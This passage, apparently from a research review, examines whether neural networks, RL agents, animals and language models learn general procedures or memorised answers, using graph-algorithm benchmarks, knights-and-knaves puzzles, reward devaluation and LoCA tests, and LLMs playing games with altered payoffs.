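| k-th smallest number | 3 | 0 | 18 | 68 | 44 | 50 |
| Connected parts of a graph | 40 | 82 | 22 | 71 | 85 | 25 |
| Some numbers add up to a target | 18 | 30 | 2 | 80 | 72 | 85 |
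| Three numbers add up to a target | 81 | 28 | 60 | 82 | 25 | 66 |

The tropical transformer does better in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, but its scores differ widely between tests. It finds boundary points almost perfectly in longer inputs but scores only 34 when the coordinates are larger than in training. When finding connected parts of a graph, it handles new values but fails on disturbed inputs. Hashemi and colleagues regard success on all three tests as strong evidence that a model has learned the underlying procedure. The tropical transformer comes close to that standard only on the task of finding numbers that add up to a target.

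### Where the graph benchmark stands now

Scores on CLRS-30 have risen quickly. Mahdavi and colleagues' best average in 2022 was 74 per cent, over the 24 tasks left after they merged duplicates. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, January 2026) reported 96.64 per cent over all 30 tasks. The network stores information about every pair of nodes and updates each pair through a third node. Ten of the 30 scores came from training with hints, which show the network the algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

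Mohsenvand's network, published in November 2026, also works on pairs but trains on final answers alone. It averages 97.04 per cent with a separate model for each task and 97.20 per cent with one model for all thirty tasks. The average is 97.98 per cent with a suitable version of the network chosen for each task, but 94.77 per cent with the choices Mohsenvand registered before seeing the results.

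These scores cover graphs with more nodes but not longer chains of reasoning. In the official 64-node test for Bellman-Ford, the routes in the answers have only four to seven edges, while a route in a 16-node training graph can have up to fifteen. A network could pass with a procedure that fails beyond a fixed number of edges.

Mohsenvand therefore tested the network on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the source, and asked it to name the town before each one on its shortest route. The version that passes real numbers between rounds got 58, 27 and 137 towns right with three training seeds. All its mistakes were on towns at least 27 roads from the source. Another version, which passes on only the results of comparisons, such as whether one count is larger than another, got every town right with all three seeds. However, Mohsenvand had built the addition and comparison of route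 lengths into that version, so its success does not show that training discovered the whole of Bellman-Ford. The guarantees for Bellman-Ford networks likewise covered a fixed number of rounds, whatever the size of the graph.

A change that preserves the correct answer gave a similar result. Suppose every town has a number, and each road's length changes by the number at its start minus the number at its end. Every route between the same two towns then changes by the same amount, so the shortest route stays the shortest. Mohsenvand applied recodings of this kind, which preserve every comparison that matters, to 41 models that pass on only comparisons. None of their 5.3 million answers changed. The version with real numbers changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers on Bellman-Ford.

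Rare cases are another weakness. In one task, the network must divide a directed graph into groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Most errors occurred in groups where edges from outside lead to several different nodes. Such groups are rare in small random graphs. Mohsenvand altered 16-node graphs one edge at a time, kept those on which several trained models disagreed, and added them to the training data. This raised the score on 64-node graphs from 90.0 to 97.1 per cent, so the original failure on larger graphs was partly due to a lack of suitable small examples.

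### Knights and knaves

Mazes and graphs test small networks built for one task. Logic puzzles can test whether a language model that has memorised its training problems can also learn to solve new ones. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The task is to work out who is a knight and who is a knave.

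Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave", and Bob says "We are both knaves". Bob cannot be a knight, because his statement would then be false. He is a knave, so they are not both knaves, and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he cannot be a knave, because his statement would then be true. He is therefore a knight, and Ann is a knave. The same kind of reasoning solves both versions, but changing a few words reverses the answer.

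Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles, solves them and makes small changes. Some changes replace a statement, or part of one, so that the solution is different. Others affect only the language, such as the names or the order of the statements. The memorisation score combines a model's accuracy with its consistency, which is the share of solved puzzles that it still solves after a change:

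memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those after the change, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 45/90 = 0.5. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, which is the share of all puzzles that the model solved at first and then got wrong.

A model can get a high score without memorising anything. If it has an independent 70 per cent chance of solving any puzzle, original or altered, its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A low score can also mean that the model solves almost nothing. It is therefore most useful to compare training puzzles with new ones, because a model that has memorised answers should lose more when the tester alters a training puzzle than when the tester alters a new one.

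### Results on altered puzzles

Xie and colleagues first tested 17 language models from 2024. OpenAI's o1, which reasons for longer, solved 86 per cent of the puzzles with eight people. No other model solved more than 11 per cent of those, or more than 70 per cent of the puzzles with two people. The researchers then fine-tuned two weaker models, Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of people. They trained some versions on answers alone and others on worked solutions.

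GPT-4o-mini came close to 100 per cent on its training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation scores reached about 0.5. The fine-tuned models were generally more accurate on training puzzles than on new ones, but they also lost a larger share of their correct answers when the puzzles changed, as they should if they had memorised answers. Memorisation scores were higher for changes to the logic than for most changes to the wording, so the models had stored more than the exact wording.

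Defining knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers made the puzzles much harder for the models than other changes to the wording did. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept to the usual idea of a knight as an honest character. If so, the high score reflects a fixed association with the word "knight" and is weak evidence that the model had stored the answers to particular puzzles.

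### Transfer to other numbers of people

The same models also improved on new puzzles. Fine-tuning on puzzles with a given number of people usually raised accuracy on puzzles with fewer or more people, and the gains were largest on puzzles with up to six. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Guessing each person's role at random would solve 0.4 per cent. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model could not have stored more than a tiny fraction of the answers.

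After training Llama3-8B on answers alone, Xie and colleagues also gave it 200 true and 200 false statements about a puzzle and fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to its internal activations. In the middle layers, around the 14th or 15th, the probe separated true from false almost perfectly. For puzzles with more people, the probe did well only in later layers.

Xie and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy on the same 400 statements they used to fit it, so the accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Each layer of Llama3-8B has 4,096 activations, enough for a classifier to separate 400 examples even if their labels are random. But the probe did much worse on the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statements. The result does not show that the model used this information to reach its answers.

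In another experiment, every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, which it could not have done by repeating the answers it had seen. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. But if the number of wrong roles is equally likely to be anything from one to five, three of the five roles are wrong on average, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what an answer should look like. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers to its five-person training puzzles were wrong, but it did when at most half were.

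### How memorising and generalising grew together

During fine-tuning, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose while the share of solved puzzles that it lost after a change fell. An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen:

| Out of 100 training puzzles | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 95 |
| Still solved after a change | 8 | 38 |
| Share of solved puzzles lost | 80% | 60% |
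| Memorisation score | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The number of puzzles that depend on memorised answers rises from 32 to 57, but the number the model solves in both versions rises faster, from 8 to 38. A higher memorisation score does not mean the model has become worse at solving new puzzles.

It is hard to predict which puzzles a model will solve consistently. Xie and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish these from puzzles that a model solved only in their original form. They scored each classifier by how often it correctly ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each type, so guessing would score 0.5. For models trained on answers alone, classifiers based on the text scored about 0.63, and one based on Llama3-8B's internal activations scored 0.70.

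Memorisation can still hurt performance on individual problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine newer models on well-known riddles and on altered versions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the altered versions needed a literal answer. The other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

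## Changed rewards in animals and reinforcement learning agents

Decades before anyone tried this on language models, psychologists changed payoffs to test what animals had learned. In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. When the animal gets the lever back, pressing it no longer produces food. A drop in pressing indicates that the animal uses the food's current value, while an animal that presses as much as before is acting out of habit. In the terms of the earlier tests, devaluation is an answer-changing payoff perturbation, because pressing used to be worth the effort and no longer is.

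### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the rats had pressed for sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill.

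In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats when no food was available. Both groups had acquired an aversion to one food, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. The rats must have learned something about which food the lever produced, not just a tendency to press.

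The test has to take place without food because a rat that receives the devalued food can learn during the test that pressing no longer produces something it wants. In the rat experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, devaluation made no difference to pressing until the lever produced food again, when the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. If the test had included food, their habit would have looked like a response to the changed reward.

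A rat may also keep pressing because it has not yet learned that the food is worse. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sucrose solution. They injected some rats with lithium chloride immediately after the rats drank the solution, and others six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, they injected every rat immediately and let half of them taste sucrose again before the test. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than the rest.

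Balleine and colleagues conclude that for actions further from the food in the sequence, a rat has to taste the food again to learn that it is now unpleasant. Robert Rescorla had found that rats pressed less even without this extra taste, possibly because their actions came closer to the food.

### Cached values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained these results in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A model-free agent stores one number, called a cached value, for each action in each situation. This number estimates how much reward will eventually follow. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, then plans by searching through the possible consequences.

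Suppose pressing the lever puts food in a tray, going to the tray lets the rat eat, and eating is worth 1. After training, both actions have a cached value of 1. If the food's worth then falls to 0, a planner can trace the steps from lever to tray to food and find that pressing is now worth 0. The cached value of pressing is still 1, because it contains no record of which food the lever produces.

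Cached values do adjust if the food keeps coming, but with a delay. Suppose each experience moves a cached value halfway towards its target, and the target for pressing is the current cached value of going to the tray. On the first trial after devaluation, the value of going to the tray falls from 1 to 0.5 and the value of pressing stays at 1. The value of pressing doesn't fall until the second trial, when it drops to 0.75.

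An animal can switch from planning to habit. After moderate training, devaluation reduces a rat's lever pressing, but after extensive training on one lever and one food it no longer does. Rats trained extensively on two actions for two different foods still respond to devaluation. Damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, prevents the switch to habit, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex removes the response to devaluation even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are more certain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each step of the search can add errors. Habit uses cached values, which take longer to learn but need no search.

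Like a memorised mapping, a cached value gives the right answer only while the payoffs stay the same. But an animal's failure on a devaluation test does not show exactly what it has stored. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* contrasts the theory that habits come from past values with a rival theory based on sequences of actions, and either could explain why a rat keeps pressing the lever after devaluation.

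### The Local Change Adaptation test

A similar test exists for artificial agents. In Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*, an environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Training has three phases:

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where the agent starts |
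|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

During phase 2, the agent can learn that T1 now gives less reward, but it cannot visit T2 or the area between the goals. The experiment tests whether its choices in those places change anyway.

One version uses a grid of 25 by 4 cells, in which each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.97. From a cell twelve steps from both goals, T1 is at first worth 4 × 0.97¹² = 2.78 and T2 is worth 1.39. After the change, T1 is worth only 0.69, so the agent should head for T2 instead, although nothing near that cell has changed.

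Van Seijen and colleagues measured performance in phase 3. At regular intervals, they paused training, started the agent between the two goals and recorded the fraction of attempts, fᵢ, in which it reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × (training steps between tests).

If an agent is tested every 500 steps and succeeds in none of its attempts at the first test, half at the second, and all at every later test, its regret is 500 + 250 = 750. An ideal planner succeeds in every attempt from the first test, so its regret is zero.

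The table shows the regret of four methods on the grid, in thousands of steps. Sarsa is a model-free method that uses cached values.

| Method | Trained only with the new rewards | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planning with a learned model | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same planner, with irrelevant information that makes the grid five times larger | 33.0 | 0 |
| Learned model, updating one value per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |

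Without the first two phases, the planner with irrelevant information learned slightly more slowly than Sarsa. Measuring learning speed on a single task would therefore have missed the difference between them that LoCA revealed.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a model-based agent that had achieved leading results on Atari games. Their task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa and zero for an ideal planner. With other settings that still allowed MuZero to solve the task, its regret was as high as 6,120 steps.

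A further experiment on the grid suggested one possible reason. A model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680 steps, but models that predicted two and five steps ahead had regrets of 24,870 and 34,770. An agent's position in five steps depends on what it does in the meantime, so the longer predictions were based on the agent following its old route. Yet when the agents trained only with the new rewards, longer predictions helped them learn faster.

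### What the revised test found

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argued in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that LoCA regret shows whether a method adapts but otherwise "does not tell much about model-based learning". In phase 3 the agent can explore everywhere again, so even a model-free agent can learn the new task. Better exploration or a better representation of the environment can speed up this learning and lower the regret without planning.

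The revised test classifies agents only as adaptive or non-adaptive. An agent is adaptive if its average reward is close to the best possible in phase 1 and again in phase 2, while its training is still limited to the zone around T1. An agent that does not learn the original task well enough in phase 1 is not classified.

Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents that all learned a model of the grid and performed similarly in phase 1. Only one adapted, and it used its model to update the values of randomly chosen cells. Another updated only the value of the cell it was in, so its values for other cells stayed out of date. The third failed because its two-step predictions were based on the old route.

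Both failing agents scored lower in phase 2 than Sarsa, which had no model. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An agent can therefore score higher on the changed task by repeating the old answer. The altered game of matching pennies had the same problem, since the old 50/50 answer scored better than going for the larger prize.

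Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model from images. The task was to move the tip of a two-part arm to one of two targets. PlaNet trained for 300,000 steps in phase 1 and 250,000 in phase 2, and DreamerV2 for 1 million and 500,000. Neither adapted in phase 2, even when the researchers cleared the agents' stored experience between phases. When they kept this experience, no run of either agent exceeded 80 per cent of the best possible reward in phase 3, although the arm could reach both targets again. DreamerV2 did not switch to the better target even after much longer training.

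A simpler agent, adaptive linear Dyna, adapted to changed rewards on Mountain Car, even when random actions replaced half of its choices. An earlier version had failed. Both learned a model, but the earlier version planned from artificial states and the adaptive one from states it had visited.

### Outdated experience

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. When an ordinary buffer is full, each new sample replaces the oldest one. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) showed how such a buffer can cause an agent to fail the LoCA test.

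With a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, when the true reward was 1. This prediction is halfway between the old and new rewards, which is what an equal mixture of old and new samples would produce. Since the reward at T2 was 2, even a perfect planner using this prediction would choose T1. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the reward at T2, because new samples from around T1 had replaced the samples from everywhere else.

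Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the rule for deleting samples so that, when a neighbourhood is full, a new sample replaces the oldest one in that neighbourhood instead of the oldest in the whole buffer. With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible reward in phase 2, so their earlier failures were not evidence that they could not plan.

Whether an agent passes can also depend on when the test ends. On an 8×8 grid, a simpler agent with a very large ordinary buffer almost reached the best possible reward during phase 2, then got worse as samples from other parts of the grid disappeared from the buffer. The new buffer solved this problem with about 26,000 samples instead of 1.8 million. These experiments changed only the rewards, and in the main arm task the agent needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Longer tasks may require better planning as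 well as better data.

### Simple strategies that imitate planning

An agent can adapt to changed rewards without planning. Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed for people in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. A person first chooses action A or B. Action A leads to state a 70 per cent of the time and to state b otherwise, while action B does the reverse. The person then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift over time.

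Suppose someone chooses A, happens to arrive in b and receives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A came before the reward, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b. Researchers have often treated switching to B as a sign of planning.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated other strategies that produce the same switch. In their simplified version of the task, action A leads to state a 80 per cent of the time, and action B leads to state b equally often. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the two probabilities swap from time to time. An agent can follow a fixed rule of choosing A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and choosing B otherwise. It doesn't need to search through the consequences of its actions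 to follow this rule.

The rule works well. Suppose a is currently the better state. The rule then chooses A with probability 0.8, whichever state the last trial ended in. Choosing A brings a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and choosing B with probability 0.32, so between swaps the rule earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 61 per cent, of trials. In the simulations, an ordinary model-free agent earned a reward on 59 per cent of trials and a planner on 65 per cent.

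Researchers can detect this rule by looking at the effect of earlier trials, because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier ones. A strategy that keeps a running estimate of which state is better, and has a fixed response to each possibility, is harder to detect. Its choices showed much the same pattern as the planner's over several trials, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by checking which strategy's predictions better fitted the whole sequence of choices, but this works only for strategies that the researchers have thought to include.

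These shortcuts depend on regularities that an agent can learn when the rewards swap repeatedly. In LoCA the reward at T1 changes only once, so the agent can't have learned a rule such as "if T1 gives a small reward, go to T2" from earlier swaps. Training an agent on many similar changes would allow it to learn such a rule.

The two-step task can also miss differences in planning ability. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex planned worse than others in a four-in-a-row game. On the two-step task, neither the patients nor the comparison groups showed evidence of model-based planning, although all of them chose better than chance.

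### Agents that keep learning and models that do not

In all these experiments, the animal, person or agent can keep learning after the payoffs change. A rat can taste the spoiled food again, and a LoCA agent trains for thousands of steps near T1. LoCA researchers stop the agent's learning only while they measure its performance. If they had frozen DreamerV2 before phase 2, it could not have adapted, because its input images show the arm and the targets but not the reward for reaching each target.

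A frozen language model can respond to changed payoffs if they appear in its prompt. Its parameters do not change during the test, so outdated replay samples and forgetting during phase 2 cannot explain its failures. LoCA measures whether further training near T1 changes an agent's choices elsewhere, while a payoff test on a frozen model measures whether the model's learned procedure uses the new payoffs.

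## Existing language models facing changed payoffs

Experimenters who train their own model know which games were in its training data. The training data of an existing language model are usually unknown, but almost certainly include the famous games and their answers. Testers can still change a famous game's payoffs in the prompt and see whether the model's choices change. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023), an early example, used seven types of game with five payoff versions each. More recent tests also change the names and order of the actions.

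### A prisoner's dilemma turned into a stag hunt

Georgousis and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, two of them with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). Each game lasted 16 rounds. The prompt contained the payoffs, the history of play and an instruction to maximise the model's own points. The researchers usually ran each pairing five times.

In the stag hunt version described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 6 per round instead of 4. Another version keeps the original payoffs but renames the actions "stag" and "hare", and a third changes both the payoffs and the names.

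The published tables for the last two versions appear to have swapped captions. Two players who always cooperate earn 16 × 4 = 64 points each with the original payoffs and 16 × 6 = 96 with the stag hunt payoffs. But fully cooperative pairs earn 96 in the table captioned as changing only the names, and 64 in the one captioned as changing both. The table below corrects for this and shows the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated with a copy of itself when given the plainest prompt.

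| | Original | New payoffs | New names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with or without thinking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Mistral Large | 80 | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The Claude 3 models and Llama scored perfectly in the stag hunt, which Georgousis and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to the new incentives. But these models had already cooperated with their copies in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a stored habit of cooperating would have earned the same scores.

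Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking showed the clearest change. It defected under the original payoffs and mostly cooperated under the new ones, whatever the names. A general procedure should respond to the payoffs in this way. Georgousis and colleagues count Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking among the less stable models because it earned fewer points than those that always cooperated. The evidence is limited, since each figure comes from five games and some pairs cooperated throughout while others hardly cooperated. DeepSeek R1 mostly defected in every version, but this is not clearly a mistake, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the stag hunt.

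With the captions corrected, the results also no longer support the paper's conclusion that strong models fail to carry over their cooperative play when names and payoffs change together. Changing both had much the same effect as changing the payoffs alone. Changing only the names made little difference to most models, although Mistral Large's average scores against other copies fell from about 60 points to between 39 and 53.

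The models also played against simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can earn at most 32 points against a program that always defects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned 30, so it stopped cooperating after about two rounds, which rules out a fixed rule of cooperating with everyone. In the stag hunt, the corresponding program appears to play the mixed equilibrium, cooperating a third of the time. Cooperating and defecting then both earn an average of 8/3 points per round, so every strategy earns about 43 points in 16 rounds. The models scored close to that, but these scores can't distinguish good play from bad.

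### Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent

Georgousis and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games lasted 24 rounds. One version tripled the payment when paper meets rock, which moves the equilibrium towards scissors. Another reversed which move beats which, and a third did both.

The researchers report that many models stayed close to uniform play when the payment tripled. The total scores cannot confirm this, because two copies of a model playing a symmetric zero-sum game average zero against each other whatever strategy they share. Every strategy also averages zero against a program that plays the equilibrium, since all three moves do equally well against it. Only the move frequencies would show whether a model had found the new equilibrium.

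A program that repeats a fixed cycle of moves is a better opponent for this purpose. A model that spots the cycle can win every round, but if it relies on the usual rule that paper beats rock, it will lose in the reversed game. The table gives average points against this program for two kinds of prompt, one for a direct move and one for step-by-step thinking before the move.

| | Original | Reversed | Tripled payment | Both |
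|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 13.6 | −12.4 | 35.0 | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step by step | 19.6 | 18.4 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 18.2 | −2.6 | 34.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step by step | 19.6 | 15.8 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 14.8 | −7.4 | 15.2 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 19.0 | −8.2 | 37.0 | −8.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the reversed game when it answered directly and won it when it reasoned first. Llama lost either way. Random moves would average zero, so a clearly negative score suggests that a model has detected the pattern and is applying the familiar rule to it. The most extreme case was Mistral Large, which lost 40 points in each of two games in the version with both changes, using the majority vote of five direct answers. A player who loses every round to an opponent that cycles evenly through the three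 moves also loses 40 points (8 × 3 + 16 × 1).

The high scores with the tripled payoff are weaker evidence that the models used the payoffs, because a player who knows the opponent's next move should play whatever beats it, however large the payoff. The tripling only raises the score for winning every round from 24 points to 40.

### An ultimatum game in which rejection pays 40

A payoff test is most informative where memory and calculation recommend different actions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, looked for such cases with a set of social games called SILICA. The twelve models have openly available parameters and are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each game has four versions:

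- the original game
- the same payoffs with a new story and new names for the actions
- a new presentation with somewhat different numbers
- payoffs under which the well-known human result is no longer profitable.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so accepting earns the responder more only when the offer is above 40.

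A model could have memorised how people behave or the textbook advice to accept everything. The table compares both with a calculation from the new payoffs.

| Offer | Calculation | Human habit | Textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25 or 30 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 33 or 37 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 40 | Either | Accept | Accept |
| 45 or 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 can show whether a model is calculating from the payoffs or following the human habit. In the first design, the same model played both roles, so it saw only its own offers. In the original game, eight of the twelve models offered between 47 and 60 points on average, and three offered between 20 and 22. Seven of the nine models examined in the altered version never received an offer in the 30 to 40 range. A model that always offered itself 50 and accepted would have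 had the same rejection rate whether or not it used the new payoffs.

Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, twenty times each and in both versions. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, set its threshold where the payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The other models behaved in several different ways:

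- Qwen3-14B raised the highest offer it usually rejected from 25 to 33, and Qwen2.5-7B raised it from 33 to 40.
- Qwen2.5-14B lowered it from 33 to 10 and Mistral from 50 to 45, although rejecting had become more attractive.
- Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the original game. In the altered one it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37.
- Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would have paid 40.
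- Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 rejected offers too rarely and irregularly to have a threshold.
- Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected almost everything in the original game, where accepting always pays.

The count of one model in twelve may be slightly strict. Bin Tareaf says that Qwen2.5-7B moved towards the right threshold without reaching it, but when rejection yields 40, a model offered 40 receives the same amount whether it accepts or rejects.

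The position of the threshold is more informative than the share of correct decisions, because two strategies that ignore the payoffs can still score well. On this schedule, following the human habit and rejecting every offer each produce a profitable answer to seven of the nine offers, or 78 per cent. Both exceed the study's 70 per cent standard for following the payoffs.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gave another sign of memory. In the usual ten-round game, people tend to defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was better in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but did so in 32 per cent of final rounds, even though defecting could only lower its score. Three of ten models showed this pattern.

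These models are small, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill was the only one trained to reason at length, so its success may come from that training or from some other difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recovery in reversed rock-paper-scissors is better evidence that reasoning helps, because only the prompt changed.

### Effects of names, order and wording

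A change in behaviour after a payoff edit is weak evidence that a model responds to payoffs if edits that leave the payoffs unchanged have effects of the same size. Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma and kept every word and payoff the same. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points from 85 per cent, and Llama-3.1's fell by 40 points. Testers who inadvertently changed the order along with the payoffs could easily mistake the effect of the order for a response to the payoffs.

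Most harmless edits had no clear effect. Changes that only presented the same information differently, such as a table instead of a sentence, significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or set-up, such as the agent's character or the number of players, did so in 56 of 111. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points, so testers have to use the same prompting method before and after a payoff change.

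The order of a list also misled Bin Tareaf. In a naming game, 24 agents met in random pairs and each proposed one of ten names, trying to settle on a common one. Six models agreed almost at once. For the five with surviving records, both agents proposed the first name on the list in each of the first 20 meetings. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating.

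When each agent received the names in a different random order, these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, but each still settled on a single name. Their instant agreement had partly come from the shared list, but a preference for particular names remained.

### Preferences as a rival explanation

A model may calculate the payoffs correctly and still not choose the action that earns it the most points. Developers train chat models to be helpful and considerate, which could make a model also give weight to the other player's points. A model might also interpret its task as earning as many points as possible for both players, or as playing the way a reasonable person would.

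The altered ultimatum game does not separate memory from generosity. Suppose a responder gives the proposer's points a weight w compared with its own, and the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. Accepting an offer x is then worth x + w(100 − x), and rejecting is worth 40. The responder should accept if

x > (40 − 100w) / (1 − w).

With w = 0, the threshold is 40. With w = 0.12, it is 31.8, so the responder rejects 30 but accepts 33 and 37. With w = 0.4, it is zero and the responder accepts everything, as Qwen3-8B did.

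Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B, which rejected an offer of 30 and accepted one of 33, the clearest case of a memorised human threshold. A calculation slightly generous to the other player gives the same choices, and also predicts that the model will accept every offer in the original game, where rejection gives both players nothing. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in that game. If this means it accepted every offer, generosity fits both versions better than memory does, because people do have a threshold in the original game.

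One more change to the payoffs would separate these explanations. If rejection paid the responder 40 and also paid the proposer 60, the responder would compare x + w(100 − x) with 40 + 60w. The threshold would be 40 for every w below 1, but a model that had memorised the human habit would still accept offers of 33 and 37.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same ambiguity. When Bin Tareaf described the agents as self-interested, Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B went from always cooperating to never cooperating, although the payoffs were the same. Their earlier cooperation may have reflected the role they assumed they were playing, not an inability to recognize that defection has the higher payoff. Or they may simply associate the word "self-interested" with defecting. A tester could check by giving the same description in a game where cooperation has the higher payoff, since a model that used the payoffs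 would then cooperate.

In a repeated game, a selfish player may cooperate to avoid retaliation, so cooperation is not always a sign of generosity. Georgousis and colleagues told their models to maximise points, and cooperating with a partner who reciprocates can be a good way to do that.

Han and colleagues' experiment with scaled penalties adds a further clue. They found that cooperation rose with the stakes. Scaling should not affect a perfectly consistent player, whether selfish or generous, but a less consistent one may follow its preferences more closely when more is at stake. A common model of such choices gives the probability of cooperating as

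1 / (1 + e^(−kd)),

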